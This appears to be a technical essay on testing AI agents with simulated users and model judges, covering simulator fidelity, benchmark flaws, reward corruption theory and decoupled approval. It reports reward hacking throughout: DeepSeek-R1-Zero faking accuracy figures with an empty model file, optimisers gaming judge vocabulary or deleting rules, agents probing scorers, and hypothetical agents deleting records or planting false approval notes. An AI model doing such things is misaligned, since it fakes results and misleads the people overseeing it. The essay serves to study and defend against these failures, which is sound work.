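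What these ratings show about self-grading depends on which transcripts the models read. The study describes people and models rating the same conversations, and its results with a second agent support this. When the researchers replaced the first agent, GPT-5.2, with Gemini-3.1-Pro, all five models they retested had exactly the same rating agreement as before. That would be very unlikely if each model had graded its own new conversations, so the models seem to have graded the human participants' transcripts.

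GPT-5.1 was thus generous about conversations that other users had found frustrating. A simulated user that grades its own conversation would be grading an easier one, and it might also favour its own messages or the agent that responded well to them. The study gives a reason to keep the grading separate, but it doesn't measure how much these effects together would inflate a self-graded score.

Real customers are also imperfect judges. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench's rule had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it had passed. The rule is sometimes too strict and rejects a valid alternative solution, but a customer often can't tell whether the agent broke the company's policy. If the support agent refunds the kettle after 45 days, the customer gets what she wanted and will probably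 report a success. A simulated customer that imitated people perfectly would make the same mistake.

### Different users, different failures

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined which failures appear with which users. They tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. It solved between 67.0 and 75.9 percent of them, depending on which of four models played the customer. The researchers then selected 18 tasks and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. Most groups had about 40 people, who did four tasks each.

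The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent succeeded or made each type of error. An episode can contain several errors. The American rows cover all ages, and the other human rows cover ages 18 to 34.

| User | Success | Right action, wrong details | Missing action | Extra action | Wrong or missing information for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (GPT-4o) | 50.0 | 32.2 | 17.8 | 5.6 | 31.4 |
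| US, Standard American English | 50.6 | 25.2 | 18.5 | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| India | 46.2 | 33.3 | 18.2 | 7.9 | 20.4 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 38.5 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 23.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 33.8 | 22.3 | 10.8 | 21.7 |

The agent had almost the same success rate with the simulated user as with the speakers of Standard American English, but it failed in different ways. It was about twice as likely to give the simulated user wrong or incomplete information, and it took unnecessary actions more often with people. A developer who compared only the success rates would conclude that the simulation was accurate for this group.

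The paper also examines 45 failed conversations of each kind to determine who caused the failure. The agent alone was at fault in 22 of the simulated conversations and 11 of the human ones, while the user alone was at fault in 18 of the simulated conversations and 28 of the human ones. A developer testing with simulated users would most often find mistakes in the agent's execution. With people, the more common problem was a customer who misunderstood the task or left something out. A good agent could sometimes have noticed this and asked, but the simulation gives fewer chances to test that.

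The agent succeeded 11 percentage points less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English, and this difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the agent succeeded 33.4 percent of the time with AAVE speakers and 52.1 percent with Standard American English speakers, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Researchers who test an agent with only one simulated customer get a single score, so they can't tell from it whether the agent works worse for some customers.

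A further result needs more caution. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. They grouped the tasks by the agent's success in five simulated runs and then used those same success rates in the comparison with people. If the agent can solve a task 10 percent of the time, the chance that it fails all five runs is

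$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

and the task then looks impossible. Even a perfect copy of a human user would therefore produce some of this pattern. With American participants, the agent solved 30.8 percent of the supposedly impossible tasks, which may be too many for chance alone. The comparison between groups of speakers doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't use the simulated scores.

### A user who only answers questions

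The choice of simulated user seems to matter less in Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, who added a user to AppWorld's coded world of everyday apps. Their 516 tasks require the agent to clear up an ambiguity, report that something is impossible or ask for approval. The facts that the agent needs from the user are in a fixed list of questions and answers:

$$\mathcal{K} = \{(q_1, a_1), (q_2, a_2), \ldots, (q_n, a_n)\}$$

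When the agent sends a message, the simulated user checks whether the message matches a question on the list. If so, it gives the matching answer in natural language. Otherwise, it tells the agent to find out or decide for itself, or to ask something else. The simulated user writes only in reply to the agent and doesn't decide when the task is finished.

With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the score was 39.2 percent when GPT-4.1 simulated the user, 44.5 percent with GPT-5 and 41.8 percent with GPT-5.5. The paper also reports a review of 312 of the simulated user's replies from the simpler tasks, of which 4, or 1.3 percent, were wrong. It concludes that the simulated user is stable and reliable.

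The evidence for stability is weaker than it appears. All three models used as users in AppWorld-UL come from OpenAI, and the standard deviation of their scores is 2.2 points. The same calculation gives 4.9 points for the seven users in UserProxyBench, but only 3.1 without GPT-5.4-mini. A test with three similar models could easily have missed such an outlier. However, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 2 points on 516 tasks, so the AppWorld-UL scores are also compatible with the choice of user having no effect.

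If the difference is real, tightly specified knowledge is a plausible cause, though probably not the only one. The users in UserProxyBench also had written lists of what they knew and an explicit instruction not to reveal it too early, but they often revealed it too early anyway. AppWorld-UL gives the user fewer opportunities to break such a rule. The user can't open the conversation with her phone number because the agent always writes first, and the simpler tasks need only one or two answers from her. On average, users in UserProxyBench followed all their instructions in 55 percent of telecom episodes, where they could also operate a simulated phone, compared with 78 to 82 percent of episodes in the other three domains.

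What the user reveals still has a very large effect on the score in AppWorld-UL. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with three levels of access to the user's knowledge.

| Access to the user's knowledge | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The user refuses to answer | 12.8% |
| The agent has to ask | 41.8% |
| The agent has all the answers from the start | 78.1% |

The middle figure also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question. If we ignore the few tasks that the agent can solve by guessing, $c$ in the earlier formula is about 0.78 here and $g$ is only about 0.54. A simulated user who volunteered the answers in AppWorld-UL could therefore nearly double the score. GPT-5.5 was also the agent in UserProxyBench, where early disclosure hardly changed its score. An agent that routinely asks for a customer's name may not realise that it needs to ask which of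 two shirts to return.

In this design, the simulator also does a small part of the judging. Coded tests check the final state of the apps, but the simulated user's matching determines which questions count as asked. If it fails to recognise a reasonable question, the agent gets neither the answer nor the credit for asking. The model produces the match and the reply in the same output, so a single call both simulates the user and judges this part of the score.

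### Following the role and resembling people

When the simulated user follows instructions, every agent faces the same task, and a failure is more likely to be the agent's fault. A simulated user that resembles real customers makes the score a better prediction of how the agent will do after release. No model appears in both UserProxyBench and the Sim2Real study, so these results don't show whether models that are good at following instructions are also good at resembling people.

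Following instructions and behaving like a real person sometimes require the same thing. A simulated customer who recites all her account details in her first message breaks the instruction to reveal them progressively and also behaves less like the people in the Sim2Real study. But real people misremember dates, skip parts of a request and give up, and a simulated user who did the same would often break her instructions.

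Training a model to imitate people hasn't solved the problem so far. The Sim2Real study included four such models, and they scored only about 47 to 67 on the similarity index. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

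It is also unclear which people a simulated user should resemble. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o, which played the customer, to use polite phrases at most once or twice per conversation. The simulated results then moved closer to those of the AAVE speakers and the participants from India and Kenya, and further from those of the Nigerian participants and the speakers of Standard American English. The agent's overall success fell from 50.0 to 46.7 percent, or three episodes in 90, so these shifts could be partly due to chance.

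If scenario writers put human mistakes into the instructions, the simulated user can follow its role exactly and the agent still has to deal with realistic errors. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user asks the agent to return everything from her last 32 orders, although she has placed fewer than that. If the agent points this out, she corrects the number to four. This method only works for mistakes that the writer thinks of.

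In the refund test, the scenario could have the customer say that the kettle arrived "about four weeks ago". An agent that trusts her would issue the refund, while one that looks up the order would see that the kettle was delivered 45 days ago and decline. If the customer always gave the correct date, both agents would decline and get the same score.

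## When the agent can change what the judge sees

A simulator can distort a score on its own, but the agent can also distort it by affecting the judge or the judge's evidence. One route is a shared machine, where the support agent could delete the record of a forbidden refund from the order table. The other is shared text, where the judge reads something the agent wrote, such as a false claim that it declined the request.

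The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. An agent that tidies up a server might delete a log that the judge needs.

### Valid tasks and valid scores

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines ten widely used benchmarks and introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of yes-or-no checks for people who build or use such tests. In the paper's terms, a benchmark has *task validity* when an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the capability under test, and *outcome validity* when a positive score means that the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

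A shared machine can undermine either the task or the score. If the support agent can open the scenario file and read that the expected outcome is "no refund", it can decline correctly without knowing the policy. The score is accurate, but the task no longer measures what the developer wanted to know. If the agent instead pays the refund and deletes the entry, the score is wrong even though the task is still valid. Reading the file may be harder to detect than deleting the entry, because the order table looks as it should.

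Some benchmarks give credit even to an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench, an agent that returned an empty response passed 6 percent of the retail tasks and 38 percent of the airline tasks, where a GPT-4o agent had scored 35 percent. In the tasks that the empty response passed, the database should stay unchanged, as in the refund test, and the reply does not need to contain any particular text. In one such task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent is supposed to check the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable.

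This flaw doesn't involve tampering, since τ-bench's agent has no access to the file system. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as an overestimate of 38 percent, but that figure applies only to the empty agent. A real agent may refuse for the right reason, and the rule can't measure how often it does. The GPT-4o agent scored less than 38 percent, so it must have failed some of the tasks that an empty reply passes. It probably made changes it should have refused, so the rule still detected some real mistakes.

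### Access to the files behind the score

Two of the ten benchmarks failed the check for isolating the agent from the correct answers. SWE-Lancer, which tests agents on software development tasks, gave the agent read and write access to the test files, so an agent could score 100 percent without solving any tasks. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write efficient code for graphics processors, ran the correct solution in the same process as the agent's code, so the agent's code could find the correct result in memory.

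Agents can also affect results through shared files or network access. BIRD, a test of database queries, neither protected its database file from changes nor reset it between runs, so one run could affect the next. One part of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, required the agent to make a web application contact a certain server. The judge checked only whether something had contacted the server, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly. Zhu and colleagues noticed the problem because agents passed this part suspiciously often. Blocking the shortcut lowered success rates by 10 percent.

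The other eight benchmarks passed the isolation check. They include GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team later built an agent that scored 100 percent on six of eight benchmarks, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld without solving any tasks. Poor isolation may not have been the cause in every case. Still, a pass on the checklist means only that the reviewers found no weakness, and they may not have looked as hard as an attacker would.

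Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that benchmarks should be secure by design, and they compile eight recurring flaw patterns into a checklist. They also say that frontier models sometimes maximise a score without doing the intended task, even when they have not been overfitted to the benchmark. A developer therefore can't assume that only agents trained against a test will exploit it.

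### Text that the agent wrote

A model judge receives its instructions and the agent's messages as text in the same input. The agent can mislead the judge with a false claim or, as Advani found, with a confident tone. The judge might also treat part of the agent's message as an instruction. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist therefore includes a check that a model judge can resist adversarial inputs.

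Of the ten benchmarks, only WebArena used a model judge, and it failed this check. On tasks with no valid answer, its judge accepted an empty reply. This error and a flaw in how WebArena matched text together inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percent.

Coded rules can have a similar weakness. A rule that searches the agent's reply for a required phrase passes any reply that contains it, however much else the reply contains. On τ-bench, an agent that output all the data in the database passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks. These scores are only slightly better than those for doing nothing, because few tasks required the reply to contain text from the database.

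Text the agent writes can also end up in the recorded state. Suppose the support agent can add a note to an order, and it writes that a manager approved the late refund. The database records the note accurately, but nobody has checked whether the manager approved the refund. A rule that compares refund amounts would ignore the note, but a model judge that reads the whole record might accept it as fact. In that case, reading the database protects against the agent's false claims no better than reading the conversation.

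### Why a score can't reveal its own corruption

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this problem mathematically. They distinguish the true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, which measures how good a state $s$ really is, from the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

The corruption function $C_s$ depends on the agent's state. It leaves the reward unchanged in an honest state but can change it to any other value in a corrupt one. If the support agent has paid the late refund and deleted the entry, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1.

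Their first result is that no agent can reliably learn the true reward if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. They measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an ideal agent that knows the environment. Under these assumptions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and a high true reward in one means a low true reward in the other.

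Suppose the support agent observes a reward of 1 for every late refund and 0 for every refusal. Either these rewards are accurate and it should pay the refund, or both are reversed and it should refuse. If it pays the refund in $x$ of ten episodes, its regret is $10-x$ in the first case and $x$ in the second. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 5, and reaches 10 if it always pays or always refuses. More episodes don't help, because they produce the same observations in either case.

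A developer who sees only the final score has the same problem. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed and true rewards. But the developer must still assume something about where the score is reliable, and can't justify that assumption from the score alone.

Knowing that corruption is rare isn't enough either. Suppose there are 100 states, none of them known to be honest, and at most two are corrupt. The agent can move freely and stay wherever it likes, and many states have high true rewards. There are still environments of this kind in which the average regret per step approaches

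$$1 - \frac{1}{100} = 0.99$$

where 1 is the maximum. This can happen even to an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. It can't identify the corrupt states, so it settles on the state that looks best, which in the worst case is a corrupt one.

An agent can limit the damage by choosing randomly among the states with high observed rewards, a method called quantilisation. In the same example, this guarantees an average regret of at most $1-(1-\sqrt{2/100})^2 \approx 0.26$. But quantilisation changes how the agent behaves, so a developer who wants to measure the agent as it is has to change where the score comes from instead.

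### Reports from places the agent hasn't corrupted

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the state is corrupt, the agent has no other observation to check the false reward against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* reinforcement learning, in which the agent can also learn the reward of a state $s'$ from another state $s$, written $\hat{R}_s(s')$. Whether this report is corrupt depends on the state $s$ where the agent receives it, not on the state $s'$ it describes.

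The agent can then learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can reach every state and can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known to be uncorrupted or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the states give a wrong reward, so the correct observations are always in the majority.

The theorem is about states an agent visits, but the same counting argument applies to separate records of one episode. Suppose the support agent refunds the kettle and deletes the entry from the order table. The payment provider's log and the confirmation email still show the refund. The developer scores the episode once from each record and assumes the agent has altered at most one of them.

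| Records available | Scores | True scores consistent with at most one altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Order table | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Order table and payment log | 1, 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Order table, payment log and email | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

With two records, the developer can tell that something is wrong, but needs the third to tell which one is false. If the agent could also alter the email, the scores might be 1, 0 and 1, and the majority would be wrong. The developer would then need five records to allow for two altered ones. One record is enough if the developer knows that the agent can't change it. If the payment provider keeps its log on its own servers, for example, the judge can use that log and ignore the order table.

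Honest reports are always correct in the theorem, but language models make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with their evidence. If three judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8 percent of cases. That benefit disappears if all three read the same altered order table.

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to several ways of teaching an agent what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the theorem's conditions only if the states not known to be uncorrupted are uncorrupted too. A method in which a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully can meet them, because the agent can receive the evaluation in the laboratory, where the developer can protect it from interference. This supports putting the judge where the agent's actions during the test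 can't affect the judge's report.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Sometimes the developer can't protect the feedback from the agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for this situation. At each step, the agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one of them, and a supervisor rates how desirable the other is, taking its later consequences into account.

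Suppose the support agent can either decline the refund or pay it, and does each half the time. The supervisor's honest rating is 1 for declining and 0 for paying. Whenever the agent pays, it also tampers with the feedback system, and the tampering adds 5 to the next rating. The table shows the average rating the agent receives for each action.

| Action that the supervisor rates | Supervisor rates the action taken | Supervisor rates an independent action |
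|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1 | 3.5 |
| Pay and tamper | 5 | 2.5 |

If the supervisor rates the action the agent took, training favours tampering. If the supervisor instead rates an action chosen independently of the one taken, the agent tampers in half the cases whichever action is rated. Tampering then raises both average ratings by 2.5, and declining keeps its lead of 1. Training no longer rewards tampering, though the agent still does it.

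The general version of this argument uses the policy gradient, a common way to calculate how training should change the agent:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest rating of action $k$ in state $s$, and $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the probability that an agent with parameters $\theta$ chooses $k$. The term $c_{s'}$ is the amount that tampering adds to the rating. It depends on the next state $s'$, and therefore on the action the agent carried out, but not on $k$. The gradient term averages to zero over all the actions the policy might choose, so the effect of $c_{s'}$ also averages to zero.

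Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by moving the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Feedback during training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
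|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval. The approval ratings already account for later consequences, so training uses only the immediate rating, and the agent gains nothing from preparing to tamper later. Rating an independent action then reduced tampering from 18 to 6 percent. This matches the rate for the agent that could not change its reward, so the remaining cases may have been accidental. The detector didn't help because the agent learned to avoid it. Each result is an average of only two training runs, although tampering rates for the approval methods varied by less than 3 percentage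 points between runs.

The supervisor in this experiment was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor might find it hard to rate an action the agent never carried out, because its consequences would be hypothetical.

The mathematical guarantee also requires tampering to affect every rating equally, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Shared text seems especially likely to violate it. Suppose that whenever the support agent pays the refund, it also writes that a manager has approved late refunds. If this adds 5 to the supervisor's rating of paying but nothing to the rating of declining, the averages for independent actions become 2.5 for paying and 1 for declining. Training would then favour the forbidden refund even though the rated action was independent of the action taken.

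Decoupled approval is a training method and doesn't score finished episodes. The closest equivalent in a test would be to have the judge rate each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Uesato and colleagues describe such a scheme with a human supervisor but consider it impractical. A model judge would be cheaper, and it would rate a proposed refund before the refund could alter the evidence. But the judge would still read the agent's text, and its rating of the proposal couldn't show whether the refund went through.

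### Keeping the judge and its evidence out of reach

The simplest protection is to stop the agent at the end of the episode and run the judge on another machine. The agent then can't edit the scoring program or see the result and try again. But the judge still needs evidence from the episode. If the developer copies the order table after the agent has deleted the refund, the copy won't include the refund. The payment log also has to be stored where the agent can't write to it.

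In programming tasks, the agent's work is a program that the judge may have to run. The scoring machine should therefore treat it as untrusted and isolate it from the tests and the recorded results. Isolation can't correct incomplete tests, however. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an incorrect repair could pass the tests on about 5 percent of tasks.

A judge outside the environment can also become outdated. OSWorld's scoring relied on details of live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points. A frozen copy of the websites would have prevented this, but its pages would gradually become less realistic.

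The judge should also check what happened rather than rely on the agent's claims. The checklist recommends that a state comparison accept every valid final state and include things the agent should have left alone. A rule that checks only the kettle order would miss a second refund to the wrong customer. The expected change should be complex enough that an agent can't produce it by chance or by doing nothing.

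The judge can still misinterpret a reliable record. CVE-Bench originally counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log. The log showed that the agent had sent the command, but not that the database had executed it. As a result, the benchmark overestimated performance by 32.5 percentage points. The equivalent mistake in the refund test would be to count a logged refund request as a completed payment.

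Developers can also withhold the answers, as τ-bench does. This doesn't help if the answer is easy to guess, and it can conflict with the need for outside scrutiny. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing both the tasks and the scoring code, but also taking measures to keep the answers out of training data. Only three of the ten benchmarks addressed this, two of them by keeping some test tasks private.

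Agents may also look for information about the judge. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Hiding only the answers would leave the scoring program exposed.

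Reporting the scores of trivial agents would reveal some of these weaknesses with little effort. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA's developers had done anything like this, by including results from a search engine. Testing an agent that does nothing would have exposed the τ-bench tasks that such an agent passes, but not a scoring file that a more capable agent could find and change.

Even with these measures, a judge in the refund test has to read the agent's message, because success includes explaining the policy to the customer. The developer can limit the message's effect by checking the payment log to see whether the agent paid a refund, and asking the model judge only whether the message explains the 30-day rule. The agent could still mislead the judge about its explanation, but a false claim about the refund would no longer affect the score.

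## What training does to the separation

The error rates in the previous sections apply to an agent that doesn't change during testing. If the developer trains the agent on its score, its behaviour shifts towards whatever scored well, including behaviour that scored well by mistake. A simulator and a judge that almost never fail together on a fixed agent can then fail together in most episodes.

### Rare joint errors

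Suppose the support agent has 10,000 wrong ways to handle the kettle refund. It could pay the 60 dollars at once, split them into two payments, or claim that a manager approved the refund. The simulator errs on 5 percent of these behaviours and the judge on 5 percent, independently of each other. If a false pass requires both errors, as in the earlier calculation, the number of behaviours that earn an undeserved reward is

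$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 25$$

An agent that chose among the behaviours at random would get a false pass 0.25 percent of the time, which a developer could reasonably ignore. But if the agent tries even one of the 25 behaviours that get a false pass during training, training can reinforce it.

Independent errors delay the problem. If the agent tries 100 behaviours at random, the chance that at least one of them is a joint error is $1 - 0.9975^{100}$, or about 22 percent. With the judge from the earlier example, which misses 90 percent of the simulator's mistakes, there would be 450 joint errors and the chance would be 99 percent. After 1,000 tries, however, the chance is 92 percent even for the independent pair. A third independent check with the same error rate would eliminate all the joint errors in only 28 percent of cases.

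The count is an illustration. Real behaviours aren't separate items on a list, and an agent tries some of them much more often than others.

### How a rewarded error spreads

Suppose one of these behaviours appears in 1 percent of the agent's episodes and always earns the reward. The other 99 percent are honest attempts, which earn it 60 percent of the time. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the weight of a behaviour by $e$ to the power of its average reward. After $n$ updates, the ratio between the two is

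$$\frac{w_{\text{exploit}}}{w_{\text{honest}}} = \frac{0.01\,e^{n}}{0.99\,e^{0.6n}} = \frac{e^{0.4n}}{99}$$

They become equal after $n = \ln 99 / 0.4 \approx 11.5$ updates. The table assumes that the honest attempts deserve all their rewards.

| Updates | Episodes with the exploit | Reported score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 62.8% | 55.8% |
| 10 | 35.5% | 74.2% | 38.7% |
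| 15 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 98.7% | 1.9% |

A developer who watched only the reported score would see steady improvement while the agent got worse. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer at the start would only double the time it takes to become as common as honest attempts, to about 23 updates. The difference in reward between the two matters more. If honest attempts succeeded 95 percent of the time, the exploit would need about 92 updates to catch up, so errors spread fastest on tasks the agent finds hard.

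Real training is less orderly, because the size of each update varies and an agent can't earn a reward for a behaviour it never tries. If an agent tries a behaviour 1 percent of the time, a group of 16 attempts, the number Simia-RL uses, would include it only about 15 percent of the time. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, doesn't change the shares, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

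The training update depends only on the reward. The support agent may have received it because the simulator invented a recent delivery date, because the judge misread the policy, or because the scoring program crashed and returned a default value. If the rewards are equal, training reinforces the agent's behavior equally in all three cases.

### An optimiser that learned the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several such errors from months of running automatic improvement loops, mostly for reviewing contracts. In these loops, a language model rewrites an agent's instructions, and the system keeps a new version if its score doesn't fall. The agent's weights never change, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but the score still determines which behaviour survives.

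In one case, the agent had to find faulty clauses and explain what was wrong with them. A model judge compared each explanation with one from a human reviewer and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser was given no information about this weighting, but it changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

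Other errors came from outside the judge. A bug in the import of human feedback labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission and lost points for it, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In an early prototype that used the loop to improve a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the scoring program silently gave every item 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the placeholder as the best version of the rubric.

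The usual protection against overfitting is to test on cases the optimiser has never seen, and Wahi does this where there are enough cases. On the largest set, scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, which is evidence against memorised answers. But a judge that overrates certain terms will overrate them on new cases too, so this testing would probably not detect an exploit like the fixed preamble.

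A judge can also overfit when a developer tunes it. Wahi's code-quality judge reached 80 percent exact agreement with senior engineers on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9 percent agreement with the reference scores on the full set of 54. The engineers scored only those 15 directories, and a language model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The percentages correspond to 12 matches out of 15 and 28 out of 54, so the judge matched 16 of the 39 model-written labels, or 41 percent. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop, but errors in the model-written labels could also explain some of it.

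Four rounds of stricter definitions and added rules in the rubric left this judge's agreement on the 54 directories at or slightly below its starting 46.3 percent. Agreement rose to 51.9 percent only after Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. These are single runs on small sets, and the gain amounts to three directories.

### Sibling models with different training

An agent that learns to exploit its training environment could also exploit tests it has never trained on. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models a command line and multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and training a small model on it. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputed the correct results, and fixed rules searched the logs for exploits. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that the checker never loaded the trained model, so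 it made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, and the gap appeared in all four types of task. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. V3's low rate might come partly from its training to follow instructions.

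Models from other companies show a similar pattern, with exploit rates of 0.9 percent for GPT-4o and 11.8 percent for o3, a reasoning model that relies much more on reinforcement learning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning and had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks, so it evidently doesn't have to produce a high exploit rate.

Exploit rates rose for all 13 models when the honest solution took more work, reaching 1.8 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2 percent for Opus 4.5. This fits the growth calculation, in which a shortcut has the largest advantage where honest attempts often fail. The small figures should be treated with caution, however. Each type of task had ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would be 1.7 percent of the steps, yet the reported rates for some task types are as low as 0.4 percent. The difference between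 0.6 and 13.9 percent is much too large for this discrepancy to matter.

An exploit in this benchmark isn't always a false pass, since a copied answer can still be correct. Repairing the environment with stricter checks and less access to grading files cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Those repairs dealt with exploits by models that had not trained against the repaired version, and an agent that had might find others.

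### A model that couldn't predict its simulator

A surprising strategy that earns a high reward may exploit an error in the simulator, or it may be a real loophole that the simulator represents correctly. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans in 72 simulated regulatory settings. In one, the model plans a trip for an air traveller who wants the lowest fare. Gemini-3-flash works out which actions a plan contains and what they lead to, then calculates the points in a second step. Since Gemini is both simulator and judge, a plan that seems to exploit the airline's rules might only exploit Gemini's errors.

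The researchers paired plans written for the same prompt, one that had earned points and one that had not. They showed the model 441 such pairs, each in both orders, and asked which plan would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time. When the higher-scoring plan came first, the model chose it in 66.0 percent of cases, but most of the excess over chance came from a preference for the first plan, which it also chose in 58.5 percent of cases when that plan had scored lower.

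This result makes it unlikely that the model could describe Gemini's preferences and used that knowledge to choose its plans. It doesn't rule out that training reinforced habits that Gemini happened to overrate. In the growth calculation, a behaviour spreads because it earns rewards, whether or not the agent could have predicted them. The paper also refers to the model it questioned only as the policy model, which could mean the version from before training. The test doesn't show whether the model had learned to exploit Gemini or the regulations, because a model that can't tell which plan will score higher also can't tell which one exploits the regulations better.

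The historical settings provide better evidence that many of the loopholes were real. In 32 of the settings, Liu and colleagues reconstructed actual regulations as they were before the authorities closed loopholes in them. The strategies found in training covered 61 percent of the later amendments, and 91 percent of those strategies matched at least one amendment. Quirks in Gemini's scoring are unlikely to have produced so many known loopholes. Training accounts for only part of this coverage, though, because the same number of plans sampled from the untrained model covered 54 percent.

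Errors by Gemini, the simulator, could still affect the rewards. Human annotators examined 46 plans in which it had recorded at least one action. Both annotators accepted its reading of the plan in 34 cases. In the other 12, about a quarter of the total, at least one annotator thought it had misread what the plan proposed.

### A test that changes with the agent

In all these experiments, the simulator stays fixed while the agent or its instructions change. A developer could also update the simulator with the agent's latest episodes, which might help because a trained agent reaches situations that the original data didn't cover. For example, DreamGym's experience model learns from recorded episodes, so it could improve if developers regularly added new ones from the real environment.

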